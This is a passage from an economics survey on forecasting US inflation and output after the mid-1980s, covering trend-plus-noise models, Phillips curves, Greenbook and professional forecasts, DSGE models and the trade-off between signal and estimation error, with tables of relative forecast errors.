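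The similar weights do not fully explain the rule's accuracy. One quarter ahead, the rule was less accurate than the autoregression even after 1984, while the model with θ = 0.65, which uses the same weights at every horizon, had an MSFE 10% below the autoregression's.

### Letting the volatility change

A single break in 1984 is a crude description, so Stock and Watson also let the sizes of both shocks drift:

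ln σ²η,ₜ = ln σ²η,ₜ₋₁ + νη,ₜ

ln σ²ε,ₜ = ln σ²ε,ₜ₋₁ + νε,ₜ

The terms ν are random changes, as in the stochastic volatility models used for forecast ranges. Here the weight on the latest quarter adjusts along with the ranges, because it depends on the relative size of the two shocks.

According to these estimates, the standard deviation of trend shocks was about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to 1970, nearly 1.5 from 1970 to 1983, and less than 0.2 by the early 2000s. The implied θ was about 0.4 in the 1950s and 1960s, below 0.25 in the 1970s, and about 0.85 by 2004, which gives the latest quarter a weight of only 15%. Trend inflation therefore moved even less in the calm 1990s than it had in the 1960s.

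The next table gives MSFEs relative to the autoregression for forecasts of the GDP price index four quarters ahead.

| | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-quarter rule | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Trend plus noise, θ fixed at 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Trend plus noise, θ fixed at 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Trend plus noise, θ estimated on the last ten years | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Trend plus noise, changing volatility | 0.82 | 0.90 |
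| Unemployment Phillips curve | 0.88 | 1.48 |

Each fixed θ works best in the period it came from. The version with changing volatility performs about as well as the better fixed θ in each period. It benefits somewhat from hindsight, because the parameter that governs how fast volatility can change was set using the full sample. The version that estimates θ on the last ten years does nearly as well without this advantage.

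In 1970–83, the Phillips curve's best years, a trend-plus-noise model that used only past inflation did slightly better a year ahead, even without hindsight (first column). Part of the Phillips curve's apparent advantage at that horizon therefore came from the model it was compared with. Two years ahead the Phillips curve was clearly better, with a ratio of 0.61 against 0.87 for the best of these models.

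### The autoregression as a weakened benchmark

The trend-plus-noise process has an autoregressive form, but it needs infinitely many past values:

Δπₜ = −θΔπₜ₋₁ − θ²Δπₜ₋₂ − θ³Δπₜ₋₃ − … + aₜ

With θ = 0.25, the autoregressive coefficients are −0.25, −0.06 and −0.02, and the rest are negligible, so an autoregression with one or two past values omits almost no useful information. With θ = 0.65, they are −0.65, −0.42, −0.27 and −0.18, and the fifth is still −0.12. An autoregression that stops at four past values omits useful information, while a longer one has more coefficients to estimate and makes noisier forecasts. In small samples, the estimates are also biased towards zero, and the bias is worse when the true coefficients are large. An expanding window adds a further problem by mixing the 1970s, when the coefficients were small, with later years when they were large.

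The autoregression was therefore a good description of inflation before 1984 but a poor one afterwards. The unemployment Phillips curve contains the same autoregressive terms, so it had the same faults, plus the error from estimating the unemployment terms.

Whether a richer model appeared to forecast better could depend on the benchmark. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) reviewed 15 years of studies of such models. In one, Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian reported a one-factor forecast with an RMSFE 20% below an autoregression's for 1983–2003. Stock and Watson attributed this surprisingly large gain to the autoregressive benchmark and the inclusion of 1983. They reached a similar conclusion about a study by Jonathan Wright that averaged forecasts from 30 predictors. Factor models, averages of many models, nonlinear equations and interest-rate models had all failed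 to produce substantial and lasting gains over the better simple benchmarks.

### Did unemployment lose its effect on inflation?

The autoregression's weakness explains why the four-quarter rule won, but it does not by itself explain why adding unemployment made the autoregression worse. Stock and Watson identified two further changes. Activity measures fluctuated less during the Great Moderation, so they would have explained less of inflation's movement even if their coefficients had stayed the same. The coefficients also seem to have shrunk.

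In their estimates, an unemployment gap of one percentage point lowered the next quarter's inflation by 0.37 points in 1960–83 and by 0.10 points in 1984–2004. When they imposed the lag pattern above and let θ differ between periods, the effect fell less, from 0.33 to 0.14. Some of the apparent flattening of the Phillips curve therefore came from modeling past inflation badly. None of their tests rejected a constant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it was constant.

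How much the relationship weakened depends heavily on how the unemployment gap, the difference between unemployment and its trend, is measured. When the trend used only data up to each date, the gap and its recent changes explained 10% of the variation in inflation changes that past inflation did not explain in 1960–83, and 4% in 1984–2004. When the trend also used later data, these shares were 15% and 12%, and the relationship remained statistically significant after 1984. Unemployment may therefore have kept much of its link with inflation but become less useful for forecasting, because nobody knew at the time how far it was from normal.

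Stock and Watson hoped that a Phillips curve with a better description of past inflation would forecast better, and recent work gives this some support. In *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026) forecast US core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy, using data for 1983–2025. Adding the one-lag error term aₜ − θaₜ₋₁ generally made Phillips curves more accurate. Curves that used an estimated common factor instead of an observed activity measure also beat traditional ones six to eight quarters ahead. Bargman and colleagues report a better chance of beating a forecast from past inflation alone, but not a reliable improvement over it.

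### Could the failure be bad luck?

Clark and McCracken (2006), in *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation*, questioned whether poor forecasts after the mid-1980s were evidence against the Phillips curve. They simulated data from models with a stable Phillips curve and from models in which its coefficients changed, then compared the actual forecasting results with the simulated ones. If forecasts are often poor even in the stable simulations, poor forecasts in real data are weak evidence that the curve broke down.

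They concluded that much of the weakness in the evidence for the output gap came from the low power of forecasting tests, which often miss a real relationship. Changes in the coefficient on the gap also contributed. For example, their later forecast period, 1990–2003, contains only 14 separate years, so one unusual episode can move the ratio a lot.

This objection weakens the claim that the Phillips curve was useless, but it gives forecasters no reason to prefer the curve. The objection also applies to the curve's rivals. After 1984 the four-quarter rule had a year-ahead MSFE of 0.89 relative to the autoregression, with a standard error of 0.18, so even its well-known win could be due to chance. The evidence that inflation itself changed is much stronger. Stock and Watson rejected the hypothesis that trend shocks were the same size in both periods (t = −4.75), but could not reject it for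 transitory shocks (t = −0.41).

Another objection is that the result depends on the years chosen. Fisher, Liu and Zhou (2002), in *When Can We Forecast Inflation?*, found that inflation forecasts were informative in 1977–84 and 1993–2000 but less so in 1985–92. According to the San Francisco Fed letter, they confirmed that the naive rule did better than the Phillips curve over 1985–2000 as a whole, but found that the Phillips curve did better in 1977–84. For 1993–2000, the rule did better for the core consumer price index (CPI) and the Phillips curve for the core index of consumer spending. They also found that the Phillips curve predicted the direction of change correctly 60–70% of the time, which contradicts the coin-flip result.

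Fisher, Liu and Zhou found that the Phillips curve consistently beat the rule at a two-year horizon, whereas the 2007 tests showed the opposite after 1984. One reason may be that Fisher, Liu and Zhou estimated their equations on rolling 15-year windows, which eventually drop the 1970s, while an expanding window keeps them.

Phillips curves forecast especially poorly in the late 1990s. Unemployment fell to its lowest level in 30 years while inflation stayed low, so the curves kept predicting a rise in inflation that did not come. Faster productivity growth, which the equations left out and statisticians had not yet measured, probably held prices down. The equations would have looked more accurate in a test that ended in 1996.

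### Does the Phillips curve help in some episodes?

In their 2008 study, Stock and Watson reviewed earlier work and also tested 192 forecasting procedures on five price indices, using quarterly data from 1953 to early 2008. Their benchmark was the trend-plus-noise model with changing volatility. The table shows results for forecasts of consumer prices four quarters ahead. Its last three columns are ratios of root mean squared forecast errors (RMSFEs), unlike the ratios given earlier.

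| | Benchmark's RMSFE (points) | Autoregression | Four-quarter rule | Unemployment Phillips curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–76 | 1.99 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 1977–84 | 2.35 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 1985–92 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 2001–07 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

The Phillips curve forecast inflation a little better than the benchmark until 1992 and much worse afterwards. In 2001–07 it was about as accurate as the autoregression, and both were much less accurate than the benchmark. When the equation with unemployment forecast well, equations with other activity measures usually did too, so when to use activity mattered more than which measure to use.

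The researchers then compared each quarter's relative accuracy with the state of the economy. Phillips curves clearly beat the benchmark when the gap between unemployment and its trend was more than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and did worse than the benchmark when unemployment was near its trend. They did well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. The good episodes were much less clearly linked to large swings in inflation. This suggests that unemployment contains information about inflation when the gap is large, but that in ordinary times the error from estimating extra coefficients outweighs the benefit. However, the gap was calculated using later data, so a forecaster could not have used this pattern at the time.

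Stella and Stock (2012), in *A State-Dependent Model for Inflation Forecasting*, built a model that does not need a known threshold. They kept the trend and noise in inflation, added a trend and noise for unemployment, and linked the two series through a shared business-cycle component, δ:

πₜ = τₜ + λδₜ + ηₜ

uₜ = τ̃ₜ + δₜ + η̃ₜ

Here τ̃ is the trend in unemployment, which serves as a drifting NAIRU, and η̃ is measurement noise. The estimate of λ was −0.37, so unemployment one point above its trend lowers inflation by about 0.37 points relative to inflation's trend. The weight on unemployment in the forecast changes over time because the sizes of the shocks change. The resulting Phillips curve was steepest in the 1970s, flattest in the 1990s and steep again after 2007.

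The forecasting gains were modest. Over the whole period, the main version's year-ahead RMSFE was 1% lower than the univariate trend-plus-noise model's. It was the same in the 1980s, 10% lower in the 1990s and 1% higher in 2000–11. Most of the gain came in the 1990s, a calm decade with a flat Phillips curve, which does not fit well with the idea that unemployment is useful only in turbulent times. Stella and Stock also used revised data, so these results may overstate the model's accuracy.

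Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2018), in *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, tested the idea of episodic usefulness more strictly. They described the procedure in a 2017 working paper. They forecast inflation in consumer spending prices from 1969 to 2014, two to eight quarters ahead, using real-time data and a rolling 60-quarter window. For each date, they subtracted the Phillips curve's squared error from the simple model's and called the difference d. They then estimated

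dₜ₊ₕ = β₀ + β₁xₜ + error

where x describes the economy and h is the forecast horizon. A positive β₁ means that the Phillips curve gains on the simple model as x rises, although β₀ also matters for which of them is better. They tried six versions of x, including NBER recessions, the recession probability from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the size of the unemployment gap, and whether the gap exceeded 1.2 points.

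On average the Phillips curve did worse than the simple models. Its accuracy relative to the four-quarter rule sometimes improved in conditions such as recessions, but against the trend-plus-noise model only the survey's recession probability helped consistently. The improvements came when the economy was weak, not strong, and they disappeared in the sample that began in 1984. Dotsey and colleagues found little sign that a large gap in either direction was enough to make the Phillips curve useful.

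The difference from the 2008 result is probably due largely to the data. Estimates of the unemployment gap change considerably as later figures arrive, and Dotsey and colleagues used only the estimates available when each forecast was made. Their sample also included the aftermath of the financial crisis, when unemployment was high but inflation fell less than the older relationship implied. In windows that included those years, the estimated effect of unemployment had the wrong sign, and the Phillips curve predicted too much inflation.

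### What did beat the simple forecasts?

Surveys could still forecast inflation better than models based on past inflation alone. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) compared surveys of forecasters and households with a wide range of models. According to Stock and Watson's 2008 review, the surveys nearly always beat the best univariate model over 1985–2002 for the price indices respondents were asked about. Phillips curves and interest-rate models did not. The surveys may have done better because people recognize a change in the economy before there is enough new data to alter a model's coefficients.

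## Did central banks, professional forecasters and theory-based models keep an advantage?

After the mid-1980s, Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters kept a clear advantage over naive forecasts only for the current quarter, when some of the data had already come in. For later quarters, naive forecasts were about as accurate, although the staff may have kept a lead over private forecasters on inflation. Theory-based models forecast roughly as well as the staff in the 1990s and early 2000s, but none of these forecasts predicted much of what happened. Economists disagree about whether such poor predictions count against the models.

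### The Fed's staff and private forecasters

Before each meeting of the Fed's policy committee, staff economists prepare a forecast that combines models with judgement. Until 2010 it appeared in the Greenbook. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared Greenbook forecasts up to 1991 with those of commercial forecasters. The staff's forecasts were so much better that adding a private forecast did little to improve them. Private forecasters also raised their inflation forecasts when the Fed tightened policy, apparently because they took a rate rise as a sign of what the staff knew. Romer and Romer suggested this could explain why long-term interest rates tend to rise when the Fed tightens.

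Much of that evidence comes from the volatile 1970s and early 1980s. D'Agostino and colleagues split forecasts from 1975 to 1999 at 1985. They used the Greenbook closest to the middle of each quarter and the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The naive forecast used average growth over the previous ten years for output, and the average change in the inflation rate over the same period for inflation. They judged all the forecasts against the figures published about two quarters later, not today's revised data.

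The table gives MSFEs, with the last two columns relative to the naive forecast. The four-quarter horizon covers the current quarter and the next three.

| | Naive forecast's MSFE | Greenbook ÷ naive | SPF ÷ naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter, 1975–84 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Inflation, current quarter, 1985–99 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Inflation, four quarters, 1975–84 | 5.69 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
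| Inflation, four quarters, 1985–99 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Output, current quarter, 1975–84 | 25.82 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Output, current quarter, 1985–99 | 3.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Output, four quarters, 1975–84 | 13.18 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Output, four quarters, 1985–99 | 2.03 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

After 1985 the only statistically significant advantage was the Greenbook's for inflation in the current quarter. At the four-quarter horizon, the Greenbook's RMSFE for inflation fell from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.7, but the naive forecast's fell from 2.4 to 0.6. Averaging over both periods obscures this change, as it does for the statistical models. For 1975–99, the Greenbook's four-quarter MSFE was 0.32 of the naive forecast's for inflation and 0.51 for output.

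The survey may have had an advantage in forecasting output even though the difference was not statistically significant. Its MSFE at four quarters was 26% below the naive forecast's, and a test on 60 quarters of overlapping forecasts could easily miss a gain of that size. The survey's inflation ratio of 1.82 seems to contradict Ang, Bekaert and Wei, who found that surveys from 1985 to 2002 forecast inflation better than models based on past inflation. Both results may be correct, because the two studies used different benchmarks and end dates, and D'Agostino and colleagues measured inflation with the price index for total output.

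### Why knowledge of the current quarter survived

By the middle of a quarter, a forecaster is partly measuring the present. Take a price index that a statistical agency publishes monthly. Quarterly inflation compares the average of this quarter's three months with the average of last quarter's three, so it is approximately

(g₂ + 2g₃ + 3g₄ + 2g₅ + g₆) / 3

where g₂ and g₃ are price changes in the last two months of the previous quarter, and g₄, g₅ and g₆ are those of the current quarter. Once the figure for the first month is out, two thirds of the total weight is on numbers that the forecaster already knows. If prices rise by 0.2% every month, quarterly inflation is 0.6%, or 2.4% at an annual rate. If g₄ turns out to be 0.5% and the other months stay at 0.2%, it is 0.9%, or 3.6% at an annual rate. A naive forecast made from quarterly data misses this information, whether the economy is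 calm or turbulent.

D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, describe how Fed staff use detailed information in their forecasts. Whelan had worked on the Fed's price forecasts. Many staff members follow a single narrow sector. For GDP, they can use payrolls, industrial production and some of the monthly releases from which the Commerce Department builds its own estimate, and they can allow for strikes and bad weather. For prices, they track details such as changes in state sales taxes and incentives on car purchases.

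This knowledge goes out of date quickly. In 1992–2001, both the Greenbook and the survey had MSFEs 3% higher than a simple average did when forecasting the *next* quarter's GDP growth. One reason, according to D'Agostino and Whelan, is that forecasters often expect a one-off change, such as a strike or an inventory build-up, to reverse in the following quarter.

The forecasters' partial knowledge of the current quarter probably also explains part of the survey's remaining lead on output in the table above, because growth over four quarters includes that quarter. D'Agostino and Whelan instead tested forecasts of growth in a single quarter a year later. The survey's MSFE was 0.89 times the naive forecast's in 1974–91 and 1.06 times in 1992–2001. The Greenbook's ratio rose from 0.80 to 1.29, and its forecasts were significantly worse than the simple average in the later period.

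### Did the staff still know more than private forecasters?

Beating a naive forecast and beating other forecasters are different achievements. D'Agostino and Whelan repeated Romer and Romer's main test on both periods, using the equation

outcome = α + β₁ × (SPF forecast) + β₂ × (Greenbook forecast) + error

If β₂ differs from zero, the Greenbook contains information that the survey lacks. The R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the two forecasts explain together.

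| | β₂, 1974–91 | β₂, 1992–2001 | R², 1974–91 | R², 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Inflation, one year later | 1.57 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| GDP growth, one year later | 0.76 | −0.97 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The Greenbook's current-quarter forecasts remained significant for both variables. The weight on its year-ahead inflation forecast fell from 1.57, which is highly significant, to 0.28, which is not. For year-ahead GDP growth the later weight is negative, meaning that a higher staff forecast tended to go with lower growth, although it is significant only at the 10% level. When D'Agostino and Whelan ran the regression on successive ten-year windows, the staff's year-ahead advantage on inflation shrank gradually, so the result does not depend on one unusual decade.

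They offer two reasons for the change. By the 1990s the Fed had convinced the public that it would keep inflation low, so the staff no longer knew better than outsiders how much inflation the policy committee would tolerate. The Fed also began to tell the public more about its policy. It announced a change in its interest rate target for the first time in February 1994, and later added statements about the economy after its meetings. If the staff's earlier lead had come only from having more economists, it should have survived these changes.

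However, the Greenbook's advantage over the survey in forecasting inflation hardly shrank when measured by MSFE. The published ratios imply that its year-ahead MSFE was 0.61 times the survey's in 1974–91 and 0.64 times in 1992–2001. The Greenbook's MSFE was also 24% to 32% below that of the four-quarter rule for inflation two, three and four quarters later, though with only 40 quarters the p-values were between 0.06 and 0.21. The regression and the MSFEs probably give different results because the regression ignores constant errors. If private forecasters kept expecting slightly too much inflation throughout the 1990s, α corrects for that error, but it still raises their MSFE.

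Hubert (2014), in *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance*, used a longer sample than earlier studies and both real-time and revised data. He found that the Fed forecast inflation better than private forecasters, especially at longer horizons, but did not forecast output better. Its lead on inflation seemed to shrink over time but remained substantial. *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions* attributes the Fed staff's earlier advantage in forecasting real activity to recessions. When recessions are excluded, the advantage before 1992 disappears.

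### Professional forecasters against an autoregression

A ten-year average is a weak benchmark when growth in one quarter partly carries over to the next. Campbell (2004), in *Macroeconomic Volatility, Predictability and Uncertainty in the Great Moderation*, instead tested the survey's forecasts of output growth against an AR(1) for 1969–2003, splitting the sample after the third quarter of 1984.

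| | Up to 1984 Q3 | After 1984 Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| SPF, RMSFE for quarterly growth (points, annual rate) | 3.98 | 2.13 |
| AR(1), RMSFE for quarterly growth | 4.58 | 2.04 |
| SPF, share of variation explained | 30% | −4% |
| AR(1), share of variation explained | 7% | 5% |

A negative share means the forecast did worse than the period's average growth rate, which nobody knew at the time. For growth over a whole year, the survey was more accurate than the autoregression before the split (an RMSFE of 2.53 points against 3.07) and less accurate afterwards (1.51 against 1.36).

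Campbell's autoregression had an unfair advantage because it used revised data and coefficients estimated from the full sample, while the survey's respondents forecast in real time. That could explain why the survey was no more accurate in the later period, but not why it was much more accurate in the earlier one, when the autoregression had the same advantage.

Campbell also tested whether the autoregression's errors and the survey's errors shrank by the same proportion. The test rejected this at the 3% level for quarterly forecasts and at the 6% level for annual ones. The autoregression's RMSFE fell by 55% and the survey's by 46%, so the autoregression overstates how much uncertainty fell for professional forecasters. Respondents' own estimates of the chance that output would fall in the next quarter did not drop noticeably after 1984.

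Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, summarize a 2009 study of the Greenbook's output forecasts by Peter Tulip, which reached a similar conclusion. The volatility of output growth fell by notably more than the Greenbook's errors did, so much of the calm came from the disappearance of movements that the staff could potentially have forecast, rather than from smaller surprises. The figures from D'Agostino and colleagues illustrate this. At the four-quarter horizon, the naive forecast's MSFE for output fell by 11.2 (from 13.2 to 2.0), and the Greenbook's by 3.7 (from 5.5 to 1.8). About a third of the naive forecast's improvement therefore corresponds to the fall in the Greenbook's errors. The rest came from the disappearance of movements that the staff used to predict and the naive forecast used to miss.

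### DSGE models

Central banks began to take DSGE models seriously as forecasting tools after Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published one in 2007 that forecast at least as well as a Bayesian VAR. In their model, prices and wages adjust slowly, households get used to a level of consumption, and changing investment quickly is costly. The model uses seven data series, including GDP, consumption, wages, inflation and the federal funds rate, and has 36 estimated parameters.

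Edge and Gürkaynak re-estimated this model for every Greenbook from 1992 to 2004, using only the data available at the time, and forecast up to eight quarters ahead, to 2006. The model looked good by the usual standard, with a lower RMSFE than the Greenbook and the Bayesian VAR for both inflation and GDP growth at almost every horizon. The Greenbook was better only for inflation in the very near term.

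They then asked how good the best forecast was, using the regression

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

An ideal forecast has α = 0, β = 1 and a high R². For next-quarter inflation, the model's β was 0.09, so when it forecast inflation one point higher than usual, inflation turned out only 0.09 points higher on average. The table gives the R² for each method.

| | DSGE model | Bayesian VAR | Greenbook |
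|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Inflation, three quarters later | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| GDP growth, three quarters later | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Change in interest rate, current quarter | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Change in interest rate, three quarters later | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Beyond the current quarter, none of the methods explained more than a tenth of the variation in inflation or growth. A constant forecast equal to the 1992–2006 average did about as well and often better, although no forecaster could have known that average in advance. Interest rates were more predictable, at least for the model and the VAR. The Greenbook's weak results for later quarters partly reflect its purpose, because the staff base their forecast on an assumed path for the policy rate.

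The ranking of methods depends heavily on the benchmark and on how much past data each method uses. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) tested the same DSGE model in real time for 1992–2007 and added simpler rivals. All the models used rolling 20-year windows. The Bayesian VAR had the DSGE model's seven variables, and the small VAR had only growth, inflation and the interest rate. The table gives each rival's RMSFE (not MSFE) divided by the DSGE model's, so a value above one means the DSGE model forecast better.

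| | AR | Small VAR | Bayesian VAR | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Output growth, two years ahead | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 1.06 | 1.12 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.84 |

For output growth, the autoregression was slightly better one quarter ahead and the DSGE model slightly better two years ahead, but the differences are not statistically significant. For inflation, the DSGE model was better one quarter ahead and the autoregression was better two years ahead, with the autoregression's lead statistically significant at most of the horizons beyond two quarters.

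The Bayesian VAR, the usual benchmark for DSGE models, never beat the autoregression. It lost to the small VAR on inflation at every horizon but beat it on output two years ahead. These results partly reflect the model's prior, which pulls forecasts towards a random walk. A random walk suits the level of a trending series but not growth or inflation in a calm period. Christopher Sims, commenting on Edge and Gürkaynak's paper, objected that Smets and Wouters had left the prior's settings at default values without checking them against the data. Clark's tests, in which a VAR with better long-run information forecast well, also suggest that a Bayesian VAR can do better than this.

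Gürkaynak and colleagues found qualitatively similar results when they replaced rolling windows with expanding ones, but their figures for inflation show a reversal. With expanding windows, the DSGE model beat the autoregression by at least 9% at every horizon, and the autoregression's RMSFE two years ahead was 55% higher. Most of the reversal comes from the autoregression, whose RMSFE at that horizon was about 0.40 points a quarter with an expanding window and 0.27 with a rolling one. The DSGE model's was 0.26 with an expanding window and 0.31 with a rolling one. When each method uses the window that suits it, they are about equally accurate. The autoregression needed a window that dropped the 1970s. The DSGE model's theory and priors seem to have given it some protection from old data, and it forecast less well with fewer observations.

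Tests of this kind also give a DSGE model an advantage that using real-time data does not remove. Smets and Wouters chose the model's structure in the 2000s, after economists had spent two decades adjusting such models to fit the same economy. A forecast dated 1992 therefore uses assumptions that nobody had settled on by then. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the model's inflation forecasts worsened over time relative to those of the simple models, and suggested that this may be because the last years of the sample were closer to a true test.

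### Can accuracy in a calm period test a model?

Edge and Gürkaynak argued that the DSGE model's poor forecasts were not evidence against it. In the model, a central bank that responds strongly to inflation offsets any predictable rise, leaving only surprises. Even a correct model would then fail to forecast inflation. But a bad model, in which inflation is a constant plus random noise, also implies that nobody can forecast inflation, so the poor forecasts do not help an economist choose between the two models.

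The argument is stronger for inflation than for output. Edge and Gürkaynak acknowledged that because both prices and wages adjust slowly in their model, a policy that stabilizes inflation would leave some movements in output predictable. Yet the model also forecast GDP growth poorly, partly because of a problem in the data. The official population series, which the model uses to convert growth per person into total growth, jumps when a census finds people whom earlier estimates missed. Edge, Gürkaynak and Kısacıkoğlu (2013) smoothed out these jumps in a preliminary draft of *Judging the DSGE Model by Its Forecast*. The growth forecasts improved notably, while the inflation forecasts barely changed. Growth was then slightly predictable and inflation was not, which is closer to what the theory implies.

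Two economists challenged the argument in comments published with the original paper. Ricardo Reis pointed out that inflation and output had fallen sharply since 2008 and that the model had made large, persistent errors. If good policy were why the model could not forecast, policy must suddenly have become ineffective. Reis thought it more likely that larger shocks had exposed faults in the model that the calm had hidden. His objection supports part of Edge and Gürkaynak's case, because it implies that calm years are a weak test. But it undermines the more generous reading, that the poor record could count in the model's favour.

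Sims objected to calling the forecasts poor, arguing that a forecast is poor only if a feasible alternative would have been better. The constant was not feasible because it used the future average, which was not yet known. The DSGE model had significantly smaller errors than the Bayesian VAR and the random walk for both inflation and growth. Sims also rejected the idea that a wide margin of error makes a forecast useless to policymakers. Edge and Gürkaynak had calculated a 95% range for inflation six quarters ahead that was 3.6 percentage points wide, and Sims replied that Sweden's central bank published a 90% range of about 4.8 points.

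Sims also thought that the calm years tested the model. Interest rates moved a great deal in this period, partly predictably. The model assumes that these movements have strong effects on spending and prices, so if it had got those effects wrong, it would have forecast swings in growth and inflation that never came. Instead it correctly forecast stability. The test is useful but limited, because it counts against a model that exaggerates the effects of interest rates, but a model in which they have no effect on inflation would also have forecast stability. Sims's claim that no feasible method was better has also weakened, because an autoregression and a random walk with rolling windows later beat the model on inflation a year or more ahead.

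A more direct test is to run the model on a period when there was more to forecast. Edge and colleagues did this for 1970–84, using revised data because a full set of real-time figures does not go back that far. The model explained much more of the variation in inflation and growth than it did in 1992–2006, which supports the claim that a calm period hides a model's ability. But in 1970–84 a random walk was about as accurate as the model one quarter ahead and more accurate further out, so the result does not show that the theory was useful.

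Testing this argument requires an estimate of how predictable the economy should be if the model is right. Edge and colleagues planned to estimate the model on each period, simulate a thousand or more artificial histories from it, forecast those histories with the same model, and check whether the actual R² lay within the simulated range. An R² near zero would then count against the model if its own simulations implied, say, 0.4. Their draft has no results for this test. It does report that the estimated response of interest rates to inflation rose only a little over time, which is only weak support for the idea that stronger policy removed the predictable movements.

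Reis proposed judging these models by how well they predict the effects of a policy. For example, Reis used the Smets and Wouters model to estimate the effect of the Fed's rate cuts after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the model, the cuts raised inflation throughout the next two years, and the effect had grown to almost 0.3 percentage points by the second quarter of 2003. Prices rose by 0.3% in that quarter, so by this estimate they would hardly have risen at all if interest rates had followed the path the model forecast before the attacks. Economists can check such predictions against natural experiments and other estimates of the effects of monetary policy. Edge and Gürkaynak also think this is the more interesting test, but Reis added that the model's poor ordinary forecasts were a strong hint that its policy predictions might not be trustworthy either.

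## Why would a calmer economy erase a richer model's advantage?

A richer model beats an autoregression only if its extra variables remove more forecast error than estimating the extra coefficients adds. If every shock in the economy shrinks by the same proportion, all forecasts improve together and the richer model keeps its lead. It loses the lead when the movements its extra variables predict shrink more than the unpredictable ones. This could happen if a central bank counteracts predictable swings or if some shocks shrink more than others. The evidence points mainly to changed relationships between variables, but why they changed is less clear.

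### Signal against estimation error

Suppose that next quarter's value of a series y depends on its own past, on another variable x, and on a shock u that nobody can foresee:

yₜ₊₁ = (effect of y's own past) + βxₜ + uₜ₊₁

Assume that x is unrelated to y's own past, so an autoregression cannot pick up any of its effect. Write σ² for the variance of u and σ²ₓ for the variance of x. The signal, S, is the variance that x explains divided by the variance of the remaining shock:

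S = β²σ²ₓ / σ²

If the forecaster knew the true coefficients, the richer model's MSFE would be σ². The autoregression's would be σ² + β²σ²ₓ, or (1 + S)σ², because its error would include the effect of x.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients from T past observations. The simplest case is a forecast that equals the average of the past. That average misses the true mean by an error with variance σ²/T, so the MSFE is σ²(1 + 1/T). Each further coefficient adds roughly the same amount again, and k coefficients multiply the MSFE by about 1 + k/T. With k₁ coefficients in the autoregression and k₂ in the richer model,

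richer model's MSFE ≈ σ²(1 + k₂/T)

autoregression's MSFE ≈ σ²(1 + S)(1 + k₁/T)

and the relative MSFE is

(1 + k₂/T) / [(1 + S)(1 + k₁/T)]

With 80 quarters of data, estimation error raises the MSFE of a richer model with 9 coefficients by 11% and that of an autoregression with 3 coefficients (a constant and two past values) by 4%.

| Signal S | Share of the variance left by y's own past that x explains | Richer model's MSFE relative to the autoregression |
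|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 0.71 |
| 0.18 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.07 |

The two models forecast equally well when S is about 0.07. At S = 0.02, the autoregression forecasts better, even though x affects y and the richer model describes the economy correctly. The richer model would need about 300 quarters of data from an unchanging economy to match the autoregression.

Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, derived a similar condition for large samples and weak predictors. For forecasts one period ahead, the two models are equally accurate when T × S equals the number of added coefficients. In the example, that gives S = 6/80 = 0.075. A predictor can therefore be statistically significant and still make forecasts worse. With one added predictor, the usual threshold for significance at the 10% level is a squared t-statistic of 2.7.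 The threshold in Clark and McCracken's test is 5.2, because its null hypothesis is that the two models forecast equally well, not that the coefficient is zero.

In the last row of the table, the extra variables have no effect, so the larger model should have the higher MSFE (*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*). Estimation error alone would produce a ratio slightly above one, so a published ratio of that size does not show that a predictor is misleading.

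The same arithmetic explains why averaging forecasts works. Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, calculated the weight that the simple model should get in a combined forecast. With q added coefficients, it is

weight on the simple model = 1 / (1 + T × S/q)

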